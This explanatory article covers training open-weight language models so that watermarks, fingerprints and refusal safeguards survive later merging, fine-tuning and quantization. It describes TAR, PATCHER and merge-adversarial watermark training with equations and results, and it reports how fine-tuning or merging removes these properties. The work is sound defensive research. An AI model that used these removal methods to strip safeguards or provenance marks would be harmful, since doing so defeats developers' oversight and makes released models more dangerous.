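# Adversarial training to make a model's properties survive fine-tuning, merging and other modifications

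## What does it mean for a model's property to survive later changes?

Many developers publish open-weight language models, which means anyone can download the weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, and change them. A developer may want such a model to keep certain traits after release, such as a hidden statistical mark in its text, a secret sign of who made it, or a habit of refusing dangerous requests. Later changes to the weights can remove these traits. One proposed remedy is modification-adversarial training, in which the developer simulates a later change during training and rewards the model for keeping the trait despite it.

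A model can lose a property even when nobody is trying to remove it. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) trained a text watermark into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta. Their detector recognised 89.7% of the English texts the model then wrote, at a setting that wrongly flags 1% of unwatermarked texts. After they merged the model in equal parts with the same Llama model without the watermark, detection fell to about 2%, barely above the false-alarm rate. Merging takes little compute and is popular because it can combine the skills of several models without further training. Users have shared more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face.

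### Watermarks, fingerprints and safeguards

A model-level property is a trait of the model's weights. A filter that screens the model's answers does not qualify because it sits outside the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that anyone who holds the model can trivially disable such tools. A property in the weights is harder to remove, but any change to the weights may damage it. Its durability is how much of it remains after a specified post-training modification, which is a change someone makes to the weights after the developer has finished training.

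The best-known text watermark is the red-green scheme, which Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) introduced in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Before this conversion, the scheme uses a secret key and the preceding token to seed a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list holding a share γ of all tokens and a red list holding the rest. The scheme then adds a bonus δ to the logit of every green token. This makes the model more likely to choose a green token when many words would do about equally well, but changes almost nothing when the next word is nearly certain, so predictable text has a weaker watermark.

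Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. In T tokens of ordinary text the expected count is γT, and the detector measures how far the actual count G exceeds it:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

With 200 tokens and γ = 0.5, ordinary text should contain about 100 green tokens. A threshold of z = 4 corresponds to about 128 green tokens and wrongly flags roughly 3 in 100,000 unwatermarked texts. In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' test, watermarked texts of this length averaged 159.5 green tokens, and the detector caught 98.4% of them. Work on durability mostly reports TPR@1%FPR, the share of watermarked texts that the detector catches when its threshold wrongly flags 1% of unwatermarked texts. A score near 1% therefore means that the detector flags watermarked texts about as often as unwatermarked ones.

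The original watermarking scheme is part of the code that picks each token. The user of an open-weight model runs that code, so they can switch the watermark off. Developers have two main ways to move the watermark into the weights. In distillation, they train a copy of the model to reproduce the probabilities that the watermarking code would produce. They can also edit the weights directly. GaussMark, for example, adds faint random noise, generated from a key, to a chosen subset of weights and later tests text for traces of that noise.

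A fingerprint identifies the model rather than its text. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024), the publisher picks a private key and trains the model to produce a specific text whenever the key appears in the prompt. An owner who suspects that an online service is running the model in breach of its licence can send the key and check the reply for that text. Researchers measure whether a fingerprint survives in two ways. In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) run the detection procedure five times, average the yes-or-no results into a Fingerprint Success Rate, and regard anything below 1.0 as unreliable. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) reports persistence, the share of planted query-and-response pairs that still work. Persistence was 95.1% for a model with 1,024 pairs after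 a light merge, in which the fingerprinted model made up nine tenths of the result. One measure can't be converted into the other, because an owner may still be able to reliably identify a model that has lost half its pairs. The 2024 paper reported that its fingerprint persisted through fine-tuning, but Gloaguen and colleagues later found that common modifications often cut the success rate to zero for fingerprints built on fixed query-and-response pairs.

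The remaining property is the safeguard, which is either trained refusal of harmful requests or trained absence of hazardous knowledge. To measure refusal, researchers send the model harmful requests and grade its replies. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, wrote 330 such requests across 11 categories, had GPT-4 score each reply from 1 to 5 for harm, and reported the share that scored 5 as the harmfulness rate. Other papers report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that succeed. Evaluators increasingly leave the grading to a guard model, which is built to classify answers as safe or unsafe. Fine-tuning changes a model's style as well as its safety, so a guard may react to the change in style. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) tests whether a guard also reacts to a fine-tuned model's answers to harmless prompts. The natural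 measure of absent knowledge is accuracy on exam questions about the hazardous subject, compared with the score expected from guessing.

### What users do to a model's weights

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. LoRA, a very popular variant that needs fewer computing resources, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small added set, which restricts the update to relatively few directions. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision, typically 8 or 4 bits, so the model fits on smaller hardware. Pruning sets the less important weights to zero.

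Merging combines the weights of two or more models without training. The simplest form is a weighted average. If model A carries the property and model B does not, then

θ_merged = α θ_A + (1 − α) θ_B

where θ stands for all of a model's weights and α, the merge weight, is the share that comes from A. Suppose A began as a copy of B, and training in the watermark changed its weights by Δ. The formula then reduces to θ_B + αΔ, so merging with the original just scales down the change that put the watermark there. Detection need not shrink in proportion. In the opening example half of Δ remained and almost none of the detection did.

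SLERP, short for spherical linear interpolation, moves along an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. With Ω as the angle between them, it computes

θ_merged = [sin(αΩ) / sin Ω] θ_A + [sin((1 − α)Ω) / sin Ω] θ_B

For two close relatives, the angle is small, so the result nearly matches the plain average. TIES works on differences between weights. In the version Scharff and colleagues use, one parent is the base. The method subtracts the base's weights from the other parent's, keeps only the largest half of the differences in each block of weights, rescales them, and adds a chosen fraction of them back to the base. This fraction is not a merge weight in the sense above, so setting it to 0.5 does not halve the base model's contribution.

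### Accidental loss and deliberate removal

Most people who modify a model aren't trying to remove its watermark or refusals, but may do so by accident. An attacker picks a modification because it removes them. The damage can be similar in both cases. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat for a single pass over Alpaca, a widely used set of harmless instructions and answers, its harmfulness rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Deliberate fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised it to 80.0%. That model dates from 2023, but newer models have the problem too. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), fine-tuning on 100 harmless Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate on two safety-trained Llama 3 models from 0% to 85.7% and 59.6%. It did much less damage to other skills the models had learned.

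An attacker who fails to remove the property with one dataset can try another, raise the learning rate, or train for longer. Durability therefore has two standards. Average-case durability is the property's mean score over the modifications that users make, weighted by how common each one is. Worst-case durability is the lowest score that any modification can produce within a stated attack budget, meaning the training steps, data and computing power available to the attacker.

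Average-case and worst-case claims need different evidence. Estimating an average requires a representative sample of ordinary modifications, and a larger sample gives a better estimate. A minimum is much harder to estimate, because the lowest score in a set of tests is only an upper limit on the true minimum, and an untried attack may push the score far lower. One successful attack that takes little effort refutes a worst-case claim, while failed attacks support it only as far as the attackers tried hard and tried different things.

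Whether a property survives also depends on the attacker's budget for fine-tuning and data. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a defender can only hope to make removal difficult. On that view, a claim that a property survives the worst case is false unless it limits that budget. Published tests are also difficult to compare because, according to *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing resistance to tampering, studies differ in their attacks, metrics and assumptions about the attacker.

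The right standard depends on the property's purpose. A watermark that survives what ordinary users do is worth having even if an expert could remove it, because it still labels a lot of text. For safeguards, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) requires that they withstand adversaries who modify the weights. This stricter standard makes sense because one person can remove a model's safeguards and share the copy with everyone else, and the developer cannot recall it.

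### How existing watermarks fared in early 2025

In the first systematic survey of watermarks for open-weight models, *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) began with the changes ordinary users make. They put several existing watermarks into Llama-2-7B, applied the most common modifications, and had each modified model write 100 texts of 200 tokens. They set the false-positive rate at 5%, which they consider high for practical use. The table shows some of their results. KGW-D and KTH-D are distilled watermarks, and KGW-D is a red-green scheme. Unremovable and GaussMark edit the weights directly.

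| Modification | KGW-D | KTH-D | Unremovable | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Quantization to 4 bits (NF4) | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Pruning half the weights (WANDA) | 1.00 | 0.79 | not applicable | 0.97 |
| SLERP merge with the original, α = 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| SLERP merge with the original, α = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| SLERP merge with the original, α = 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
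| LoRA on web text, 500 steps | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Full fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.66 |

With 100 texts per cell, gaps of a few points mean little, but the broad pattern is clear. Quantization and pruning did almost no harm to the watermark. Gloaguen and colleagues attribute this to the tools being designed to change the model's behaviour as little as possible, which also preserves the watermark. Fine-tuning on ordinary web text moves the model back towards unwatermarked writing, and after 500 steps of full fine-tuning, no method was still useful. Merging fell in between, with losses that grew as the original model's share increased.

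Unremovable's good merging scores may overstate how well its watermark survives. The method adds a layer that the original model lacks, and the survey uses a right angle for the missing layer in the SLERP formula. An equal merge therefore keeps sin 45°, or 71%, of the watermark's strength, while a plain average would keep 50%. A user could also delete the layer, since no prominent open model has such a layer.

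Fine-tuning on mathematics appears to weaken the watermarks less in the table, partly because the test texts were news articles. When the researchers tested the fine-tuned models on mathematics problems instead, none of the watermarks was durable. This is a serious weakness in practice because someone who fine-tunes a model for mathematics will mostly use it for mathematics.

The survey's figures also show how much the result depends on whether survival is judged by the average or the worst case. Across all 24 modifications tested on KGW-D, the unweighted mean detection rate is 0.77. The lowest is 0.04, after a merge that gave the watermarked model a one-tenth share, which is no better than chance at a 5% false-positive rate. The mean also depends on which modifications were tested. Eleven of the 24 were quantization or pruning, and a sample with more merging and fine-tuning would have produced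 a lower mean. However, the researchers acknowledge that merging with the unwatermarked original is harsher than most real merges, because users would normally combine models that all descend from the watermarked release.

They also tried to fix this by distilling the watermark over about 9 billion tokens instead of the usual 40 million. On GPT-2, a small and old model, this raised TPR@1%FPR after 2,500 steps of web-text fine-tuning from 0.47 to 0.63. In further tests, the benefit levelled off as distillation went on.

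Newer watermarks have improved on these scores, but modifications affect them in much the same way. In *OpenStamp*, Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) again found that quantization has little effect and that fine-tuning on web text weakens every method they tried, including their own. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, their detector still caught every OpenStamp text in the news domain at a 1% false-positive rate, but only 70% of its answers to instructions. For the distilled red-green watermark, the rates were 95% and 9%. Quantization does weaken some designs, however. *MarkTune* (2025) reports that 8-bit quantization lowered its watermark's true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate from 0.964 to 0.754, and an equal SLERP merge lowered it to 0.584.

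### From perturbed inputs to perturbed weights

None of the methods in the survey's table rehearses the later modification during training. The idea of doing so borrows from classical adversarial training, which grew up around image recognition. A change to a picture too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel it. The standard defence looks for the most damaging small change to each training picture and trains the classifier to label the altered picture correctly:

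minimise over θ: E [ max over ‖r‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + r, y) ]

Here x is the picture, y its correct label, r the alteration, ε the largest alteration allowed, and L the classifier's error. The inner step represents the attacker, and the outer step represents the defender. The classifier's weights stay fixed once training ends, and the attacker controls only the input.

When the perturbation acts on the weights, the attacker alters the defence itself. The defender now wants a low error from M(θ), the model after some modification M, and has to decide which modifications to rehearse. A limit like ε is hard to justify here, because someone fine-tuning a model can move its weights as far as they like, provided the result is still useful to them, whereas a forger has to keep a picture looking unchanged. The amount of computation needed for rehearsal also varies enormously. A linear merge is a single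 line of arithmetic, so a defender can easily repeat it at every training step, as Scharff and colleagues do for watermarks. Fine-tuning can run to thousands of steps, each depending on the one before, so a defender who simulates it, as in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), can rehearse only a small part of what an attacker might do.

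## How is a model trained against changes that have not happened yet?

In modification-adversarial training, the developer rehearses stand-ins for the changes that users may make later. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which introduces a method called TAR, sets this out as an optimisation problem. In slightly simpler notation, it is

minimise over θ: E [ L_prop(M(θ)) ] + λ L_cap(θ)

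M is a modification drawn at random from a set the developer chooses, such as a merge with a random merge weight or a short fine-tuning run, and M(θ) is the modified model. L_prop is low when the modified model still has the property, and E is the average over draws of M. L_cap is high when the unmodified model does its ordinary work badly, and λ sets the weight of this term. Without L_cap, a developer could meet the objective by filling the model with noise, which would permanently remove its knowledge of hazardous subjects along with its useful abilities.

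The two terms conflict. Quadrupling the weight on the property term in TAR reduced the model's average accuracy on hazardous biology questions after fine-tuning attacks, from 39.9% to 35.2%, where guessing scores 25%. It also reduced the model's accuracy on a general-knowledge exam before any attack, from 62.5% to 54.7%. Watermark distillation doesn't always need a separate capability term. Scharff and colleagues train the merged model to match a watermarked version of the original, so a lost watermark and clumsy writing both raise the same loss.

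Training through a simulated update comes from meta-learning, the study of how to make models learn new tasks quickly. In *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) looked for starting weights from which a few steps of fine-tuning would give good results on a new task. In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) reversed the aim and looked for weights from which fine-tuning on a harmful task would give poor results. They tried to stop BERT-tiny, a very small language model, from learning to identify a person's gender from a biography, while keeping its ability to identify the person's profession.

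After training against 16 simulated fine-tuning steps, the model was barely more useful than one with random weights to an attacker who fine-tuned it for up to 1,000 steps. When Henderson and colleagues only removed the gender information from the current weights, without simulating any fine-tuning, the attacker did as well as if there had been no defence. This is good evidence that the simulation matters, although the model was tiny and the attacker had little data.

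### One training step

Suppose the property is refusal and the modification is fine-tuning. The developer copies the current weights and trains the copy for K steps to comply with harmful requests. They then test the copy on a fresh batch of harmful requests and compute L_prop, which is high if the copy is now more likely to comply than refuse. They calculate the gradient of this loss, and a second gradient from running the undamaged model on harmless data. The developer adds the two gradients, uses the sum to make one small update to the original weights, and discards the copy. They then repeat the process with a new copy and a new draw of M.

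With merging, the simulation is much shorter. The developer draws α, averages the current weights with those of the frozen original, and computes the loss on the result.

When the simulated change is fine-tuning, the K attack steps use much of the compute. TAR reduces this by measuring the property at several points along each simulated attack, for example after every fourth step. One 64-step run then replaces many attacks of different lengths, although they all follow the same path through the same data.

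### Choosing what to rehearse

The developer first has to choose which modifications to train against. An attacker who fine-tuned a model trained with an earlier version of TAR on harmless text and then on hazardous biology raised its accuracy on the hazardous questions to 58.7%. After the researchers added a 64-step version of this attack to training, 500-step versions reached only 29.7%, and average accuracy across all 26 test attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. Training against one attack therefore also helped against others, but the researchers could add it only because they had already found it.

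The objective above averages over modifications, whereas taking the maximum would train for the worst case. Scharff and colleagues use the average, with α drawn uniformly between 0.1 and 1, and leave training on the worst α to future work. Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025) aim closer to the worst case in *OpenMarkX*. A distilled watermark survived fine-tuning on watermarked text but not on ordinary text, so they concluded that the red tokens in ordinary text cause most of the watermark's loss. They therefore generate text that favors red tokens, use it to estimate a change to the weights that would erase the watermark, and train the model to withstand that change.

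TAR falls somewhere between average-case and worst-case training. It averages over simulated attacks, but each one is an attempt to break the safeguard. Any worst-case method depends on how well the developer searches for the worst case.

Developers also choose how severe the simulated change should be. *MergePrint* (Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues, 2024) trains a fingerprint on a simulated merge in which the fingerprinted model always has a one-tenth share. For fine-tuning, developers make the simulated change more severe mostly by adding steps. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, a method that trains a safeguard against longer simulated attacks. Training against 50-step attacks gave little protection. Protection improved quickly up to 300 steps and more slowly after that. PATCHER gives equal weight to safe behaviour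 with and without the simulated attack. When the researchers put all the weight on the attacked version, training became unstable and the model sometimes wrote incoherent replies.

The last choice is the loss to apply after the modification. The developer needs a smooth substitute for a detection or refusal rate, which changes in jumps as individual texts cross a threshold and so gives no useful gradient. A poor substitute can reward the wrong behavior. Henderson and colleagues rewarded the model when the attacker's loss was high, but in a task with two possible answers, a model can achieve this by reversing every answer, which the attacker can easily undo. They therefore fitted the best simple correction to the model's outputs before measuring the loss.

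The TAR paper reports another problem with this reward. The attacker's loss rose sharply during the first few steps of fine-tuning but stayed low later. For hazardous knowledge, the paper switches to a loss that favours maximum uncertainty about the next token. With this change, the attacker's loss eventually stayed high throughout the simulated attack.

### Four ways to allow for an attacker

Simulating a modification is only one way to build a safeguard meant to survive fine-tuning. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) sorted fifteen such defences into four loss templates. In the table, L_align combines a safety loss with a capability loss, L_harm measures how badly the model predicts harmful answers, and λ, β and μ are weights.

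| Template | What the developer minimises | Simulates a later modification? |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded perturbation | max over δ in Δ of L_align(θ + δ) + λ L_cap(θ) | Only as a limited disturbance |
| Removal of harmful information | L_align(θ) − β L_harm(θ) + μ R_purge(θ) | No |
| Simulated attack | L_align(θ) + λ R(θ′), where θ′ is the model after a simulated attack | Yes |
| Coupling | L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ) | No |

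In the bounded-perturbation template, the developer looks for the most damaging disturbance δ within a permitted set Δ, which limits its size, and trains the model to stay safe under it. This is close to classical adversarial training, but it disturbs the model's weights or internal activations instead of its input. The defence Vaccine, for example, disturbs the activations while training the model to refuse. The disturbance need not resemble any change that fine-tuning would cause.

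The removal template tries to remove the information that an attacker would build on. Its R_purge term penalises useful structure in the model's activations when it processes harmful text. RepNoise, one of the defences in this group, pushes those activations towards random noise. The developer does not model the attacker's training run, but hopes to leave little information that fine-tuning could use.

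Six of the fifteen defences use the simulated-attack template, including TAR and Henderson and colleagues' method. R penalises whatever the developer doesn't want to see after the attack. Merge-adversarial training for watermarks has the same basic form, but simulates a merge instead of harmful fine-tuning. The categories overlap somewhat, as Zloczower and colleagues list AntiDote, which trains against generated LoRA updates, under bounded perturbations but also give it as an example of a simulated attack.

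In the coupling template, the developer trains the model so that learning harmful behaviour damages its other abilities. A defence called SEAM shapes the model's gradients so that an update that improves harmful answers makes ordinary answers worse. Another, SDD, uses training data that pairs harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant answers, so that undoing this training should also damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

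Zloczower and colleagues call a defence anchoring if it tries to stop the model from becoming harmful, and self-destruction if it lets the model become harmful but tries to make it useless. The simulated-attack template can serve either goal. TAR's refusal version trains the attacked model to keep refusing, while CTRAP simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the resulting model to produce a fixed error token in ordinary conversation. Zloczower and colleagues class the method in Henderson and colleagues' *Self-Destructing Models* as anchoring, despite its title. The method tries to make one harmful task hard to learn without damaging the rest of the model.

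The distinction matters to honest users. A model that breaks when someone trains it on harmful data may be acceptable, since few people do this by accident. A watermark whose removal breaks the model would be much harder to justify, because ordinary fine-tuning can erase watermarks. Even an anchoring defence can do some of this damage. When TAR kept hazardous knowledge low after an attack, the model's general knowledge was low too, and TAR's developers warn that honest users would have to keep hazardous material out of their training data.

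### The gradient through a merge

To improve the released weights, the developer needs to know how a small change to them would affect the property after the modification. For a linear merge with the frozen original θ₀, the chain rule gives the exact answer:

gradient of L_prop(αθ + (1 − α)θ₀) with respect to θ = α × (gradient of L_prop at the merged weights)

The factor α appears because changing θ by some amount changes the merged model by only α times as much. If the trained model has a one-tenth share of the merge, the gradient for θ is therefore a tenth of the gradient for the merged model, and calculating it requires no approximation.

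A toy example, meant only as an illustration, shows what this kind of training does. Suppose a watermark is a single number d with an ideal size of 1, and merging shrinks it to αd. Ordinary training gives d = 1, so an equal merge leaves 0.5. Now suppose the developer minimises the average of (αd − 1)², with α drawn evenly between 0.1 and 1. The average of α is 0.55 and the average of α² is 0.37, so the best value is

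d = 0.55 / 0.37 ≈ 1.49

An equal merge now leaves a mark of size 0.74, but the mark in the unmerged model is 49% larger than it should be. The table compares these results with those of other training rules in the same toy model.

| What the developer trains for | d, size unmerged | Size after merging at α = 0.5 | Size after merging at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No merge | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
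| Average over α from 0.1 to 1 | 1.49 | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| Worst α from 0.1 to 1 | 1.82 | 0.91 | 0.18 |
| α fixed at 0.1 | 10.00 | 5.00 | 1.00 |

Training for harsher merges makes the mark last longer, but it also makes the mark overshoot more when nobody merges the model. This is a problem for a text watermark, which distorts the writing if it is too strong. It matters less for a fingerprint, because the owner wants the secret reply to be as likely as possible and the loss doesn't penalize making it too likely. The one-tenth share that Yamabe and colleagues use is therefore less extreme than it looks. A real network can also respond to changes in its weights in more complicated ways than a single number can, so training may find a mark that survives dilution without becoming much stronger in the unmerged model.

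### The gradient through fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is harder to differentiate because each step depends on the one before. In its simplest form, a single step is

θ₁ = θ₀ − η g(θ₀)

where θ₀ is now the starting point of the simulated attack, g is the gradient of the attacker's loss, and η is the learning rate. If the developer moves θ₀ slightly, θ₁ moves for two reasons. The starting point has shifted, and the attacker now sees a different gradient and takes a different step. A matrix of second derivatives called the Hessian, H, describes the second effect. A small shift v in the starting weights becomes (I − ηH)v after one step, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves v unchanged. After K steps, the developer has to multiply K such matrices:

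J = (I − ηH_{K−1}) ⋯ (I − ηH₁)(I − ηH₀)

The exact gradient is the gradient of L_prop at the final weights, multiplied by the transpose of J. Finn and colleagues calculated this for short runs without writing out the Hessians, using an extra backward pass through the network. Long runs are much harder because gradients through many training steps tend to explode or vanish. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) notes this problem, which makes the gradient estimates noisy.

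Developers of safeguards for large models therefore usually use first-order methods, which replace J with the identity matrix. The developer still runs the whole simulated attack and measures the loss at the end, but applies the resulting gradient to the original weights as if they were the final ones. TAR gets the same result with what its developers call a straight-through estimator. They write the attacked weights as the original weights plus a displacement, and treat the displacement as a constant when calculating the gradient.

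This ignores the effect of the starting weights on the path the attacker takes. The gradient shows how to make the model safer given the displacement that has just occurred, but not directly how to make the next attack's displacement less damaging. A similar omission would change the result of the toy merge. If the developer dropped the factor α from the gradient, training would settle where the average of αd − 1 is zero, at d = 1/0.55 ≈ 1.82 instead of 1.49, and more training wouldn't correct the error. (The value 1.82 happens to equal the worst-case figure in the table.)

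Opinions differ on how much this matters in practice. *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) describes the bias of the first-order method as irreducible. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2018) cites earlier work that ignored second derivatives without ill effect. Those results are only partly reassuring for safeguards, which must make fine-tuning fail over many steps, because standard meta-learning is meant to help it succeed within a few.

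The researchers behind PATCHER worked out a bound on the error for a simplified attacker who uses plain gradient descent on the same data as the defender. Let T_test be the number of steps the attacker takes and T_train, which is no larger, the number the defender simulates. For a small enough learning rate, the error as a share of the true gradient is at most

η [ A · T_test + B · (T_test − T_train) ] + terms of order η²

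The constants A and B depend on how sharply the losses curve. B also depends on how large the attacker's gradients are compared with the defender's. The first part of the bound comes from replacing J with the identity matrix, and it grows with the length of the attack however long the simulation is. The second part comes from simulating too short an attack, and it disappears when the simulation is as long as the attack. Longer simulations can therefore tighten the bound, but they can't reduce it to zero.

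PATCHER already treats the displacement as constant with respect to the weights when computing the gradient, so the developer can also calculate one displacement and reuse it for hundreds of updates. In theory, reuse adds only a term of order η² to the bound. In tests on one benchmark, the attack success rate rose from 8.8% with 200 updates per displacement to 11.0% with 500 and 18.2% with 1,000. With 1,000 updates per displacement, PATCHER took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training.

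The same experiments suggest that first-order training can make attacks less damaging even though its gradient does not account for the attacker's path. In later rounds of PATCHER's training, simulated attacks raised the loss on safe answers more slowly. Each round used different samples of harmful data, so what the model learned from one attack carried over to the next.

Even an exact gradient would be exact only for the attack that the developer simulated, and what works best over a short run can be a poor choice for a long one. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, studied a related problem, choosing a learning rate by looking ahead through a limited number of training steps. Looking 100 steps ahead led them to learning rates several orders of magnitude too small for full-length training.

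### Bounded and compounding changes

A second toy example, again only an illustration, shows why length matters so much. Suppose each step of fine-tuning shrinks a mark by 1%. After K steps, 0.99^K of it remains:

- after 64 steps, the length of TAR's simulated attacks, 53% remains;
- after 1,000 steps, 0.004% remains.

Starting with a larger mark worked for merging, but it becomes impractical here as the number of steps grows. A mark would have to start at 1.9 times its ideal size to be at full strength after 64 steps, and at about 23,000 times its ideal size to be at full strength after 1,000. The developer has to slow the loss instead. For half the mark to remain after 1,000 steps, each step could remove only about 0.07% of what is left.

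The toy example also shows why long simulations are hard to learn from. After K steps, a change in the starting mark changes the final mark by only 0.99^K times as much, so the exact gradient has almost vanished after 1,000 steps. A first-order method treats this factor as 1, which gives a usable signal but greatly overstates how much of an early improvement will last.

Real fine-tuning may stall before it removes a property, and training against simulated attacks is meant to make it stall. Lengthening TAR's simulated attack from 8 steps to 64 also lengthened the period in which a real attack made little progress, which extended well beyond 64 steps. But the developer has to finish the defence before release, and the user then decides how long to train. Zloczower and colleagues continued their attacks for 3,375 steps, and all 72 runs on defended models left the model more harmful than it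 was at release.

A single merge cannot be continued in the same way. It is finished once the user has chosen α, and the developer can include the whole plausible range of α in training. Repeated merges do compound. If a user merges a watermarked model equally with an unwatermarked one, then merges the result equally with another unwatermarked model, the original's share falls to 0.25. After ten such merges it is about 0.001. But each merge also dilutes whatever else the user wanted from the watermarked model. If the other models also descend from the watermarked release, they contain some of the watermark, so less of it is lost.

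## Does training against merging keep a text watermark detectable?

Merging is the easiest modification to simulate during training, because the gradient through it is exact and the merge weight has a limited range. Scharff and colleagues used this in Merge-Adversarial Training (MAT), which makes one main change to an older procedure, watermark distillation.

### Watermark distillation

Gu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, showed that a model can learn to write watermarked text without any special code. Their method uses two copies of the model. The teacher stays frozen and has the watermarking code switched on, while the student has no such code. Both read the same text, and at each position the developer trains the student to give the next token the same probabilities as the teacher:

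L = average over texts x of Σ_t KL( w(p_teacher(· | x_<t)) ‖ p_student(· | x_<t) )

Here x_<t is the text before position t, and w is the watermarking rule. KL divergence measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they match. The training text can be ordinary human writing because the student learns from the teacher's probabilities rather than from the words that come next.

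The student's watermark is weaker than the teacher's but can still be easy to detect. With a red-green watermark on Llama 2 7B, the median p-value was 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the teacher's texts and 7 × 10⁻⁹ for the student's. The p-value is the chance that unwatermarked text would score as high. The watermark also made the writing less natural. Perplexity measures how poorly a second language model predicts a text, and is usually lower for more fluent writing. It was 11.8 for the original model, 16.5 for the teacher and 17.6 for the student.

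Some watermarks are much harder for a student model to learn. When the green list depended on the previous two tokens instead of one, the student's median p-value was 0.1 after 5,000 training steps and 0.012 after 25,000. Gu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary text removed the watermarks they had distilled. They left that problem to later work.

### The MAT algorithm

MAT begins with the unwatermarked model θ₀, which stays frozen, and a trainable copy θ. Scharff and colleagues repeat the following steps 5,000 times:

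1. Draw a batch of training text.
2. Run θ₀ on the text and apply the watermarking rule to its probabilities. The result is the target.
3. Draw a merge weight α at random, with every value from 0.1 to 1 equally likely.
4. Form the merged model θ_M = αθ + (1 − α)θ₀.
5. Measure the KL divergence between the target and the merged model's probabilities.
6. Use the gradient of this loss to update θ, and discard θ_M.

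Ordinary distillation is the same procedure with α always equal to 1. In MAT, the developer never measures the loss of exactly the model they will release. Only one draw in ten has α above 0.91, so most of the training uses models that contain a substantial amount of the original.

The frozen original is both the teacher and the merge partner, so the developer doesn't have to guess which models users will merge with the release.

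The main experiments also change the watermarking rule so that it raises green tokens only if they are among the 100 tokens that the teacher ranks highest, which makes the writing more natural. The ordinary distilled watermark in the comparison doesn't have this restriction, so the two models differ in more than their merge training.

### Merging two experts

The main test used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a red-green watermark with γ = 0.25 and δ = 2.3. The training text was 30% mathematics, 30% German, 30% English and 10% code. Scharff and colleagues then fine-tuned the watermarked model into separate experts on mathematics, German and French, and merged these as users might. They measured TPR@1%FPR on English, German and mathematics prompts. Each test used 500 prompts, so differences of a few points could be chance.

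The table shows the results of merging the mathematics expert with the German expert. α is the mathematics expert's share, except under TIES, where it is the fraction of the trimmed differences that the user adds. Both experts were fine-tuned from the watermarked release, and this fine-tuning had already cut detection to between 14% and 41% with either training method.

| Text | Merge | Ordinary, α = 0.3 | Ordinary, α = 0.5 | Ordinary, α = 0.7 | MAT, α = 0.3 | MAT, α = 0.5 | MAT, α = 0.7 |
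|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Linear | 28.4 | 32.6 | 29.4 | 49.6 | 46.6 | 39.0 |
| English | SLERP | 26.4 | 34.8 | 29.4 | 40.2 | 47.0 | 44.4 |
| English | TIES | 30.4 | 30.2 | 31.4 | 45.6 | 49.4 | 44.0 |
| German | Linear | 41.8 | 26.0 | 10.2 | 79.8 | 72.5 | 51.4 |
| German | SLERP | 38.6 | 21.6 | 12.6 | 84.4 | 70.4 | 49.4 |
| German | TIES | 56.0 | 53.6 | 59.2 | 76.4 | 78.0 | 76.4 |
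| Mathematics | Linear | 10.3 | 5.0 | 9.7 | 39.7 | 42.1 | 44.0 |
| Mathematics | SLERP | 8.0 | 8.3 | 11.7 | 49.0 | 53.0 | 56.0 |
| Mathematics | TIES | 9.1 | 10.7 | 10.4 | 31.3 | 32.9 | 37.0 |

MAT did better in every setting. Its average advantage in the table is 34 points under SLERP, 30 under linear merging and 20 under TIES. The paper's headline figures for SLERP are a maximum gain of 51 points and an average gain of 25. The gains are smallest in English, where the detector still missed at least half of the texts from every merged MAT model.

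MAT trains only on linear merges, but its success with SLERP is not very surprising, because SLERP and linear merging give nearly the same result for closely related models. TIES differs more from linear merging, so the 20-point gain there is better evidence that the training also helps with merge methods it didn't use.

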